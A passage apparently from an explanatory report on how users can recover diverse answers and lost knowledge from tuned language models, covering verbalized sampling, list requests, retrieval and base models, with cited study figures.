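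Users can also ask for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user requests, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Separate requests might produce the same joke five times, but asking for a list encourages the model to write different ones.

Asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers to questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers after the simple request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The model generates the stated probabilities as text,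 so they can't be taken as the share of people who hold each view.

Asking for a list of viewpoints can help users who don't know which ones exist. A student who asks for five different approaches to prison sentencing may learn about restorative justice for the first time. Raising the temperature or asking for another version may change only the wording. These methods restore access only when the new answers include a fact or position that the earlier ones lacked.

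Retrieval, in which the model searches for documents and reads them before answering, can supply even facts that have been deleted from the weights. Harmon and colleagues call it a promising remedy but don't test it. Wright and colleagues found that it can also make a model's claims more varied. But retrieval takes extra time and works only if someone has documented the knowledge and the search finds it. It also needs a suitable query. If someone in Lhasa asks for winter party ideas, a model that doesn't link the request to Losar, the Tibetan New Year, may never search for it.

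Where the developer has released the base model, users can also use that instead. This avoids the effects of tuning altogether, and it worked very well for exact facts in Khalil and Mourad's contest entry. However, a base model needs carefully designed prompts, doesn't reliably follow instructions and lacks the safety training that teaches tuned models to refuse dangerous requests. It is practical for researchers and developers, but most other people would find it a poor substitute for an assistant.
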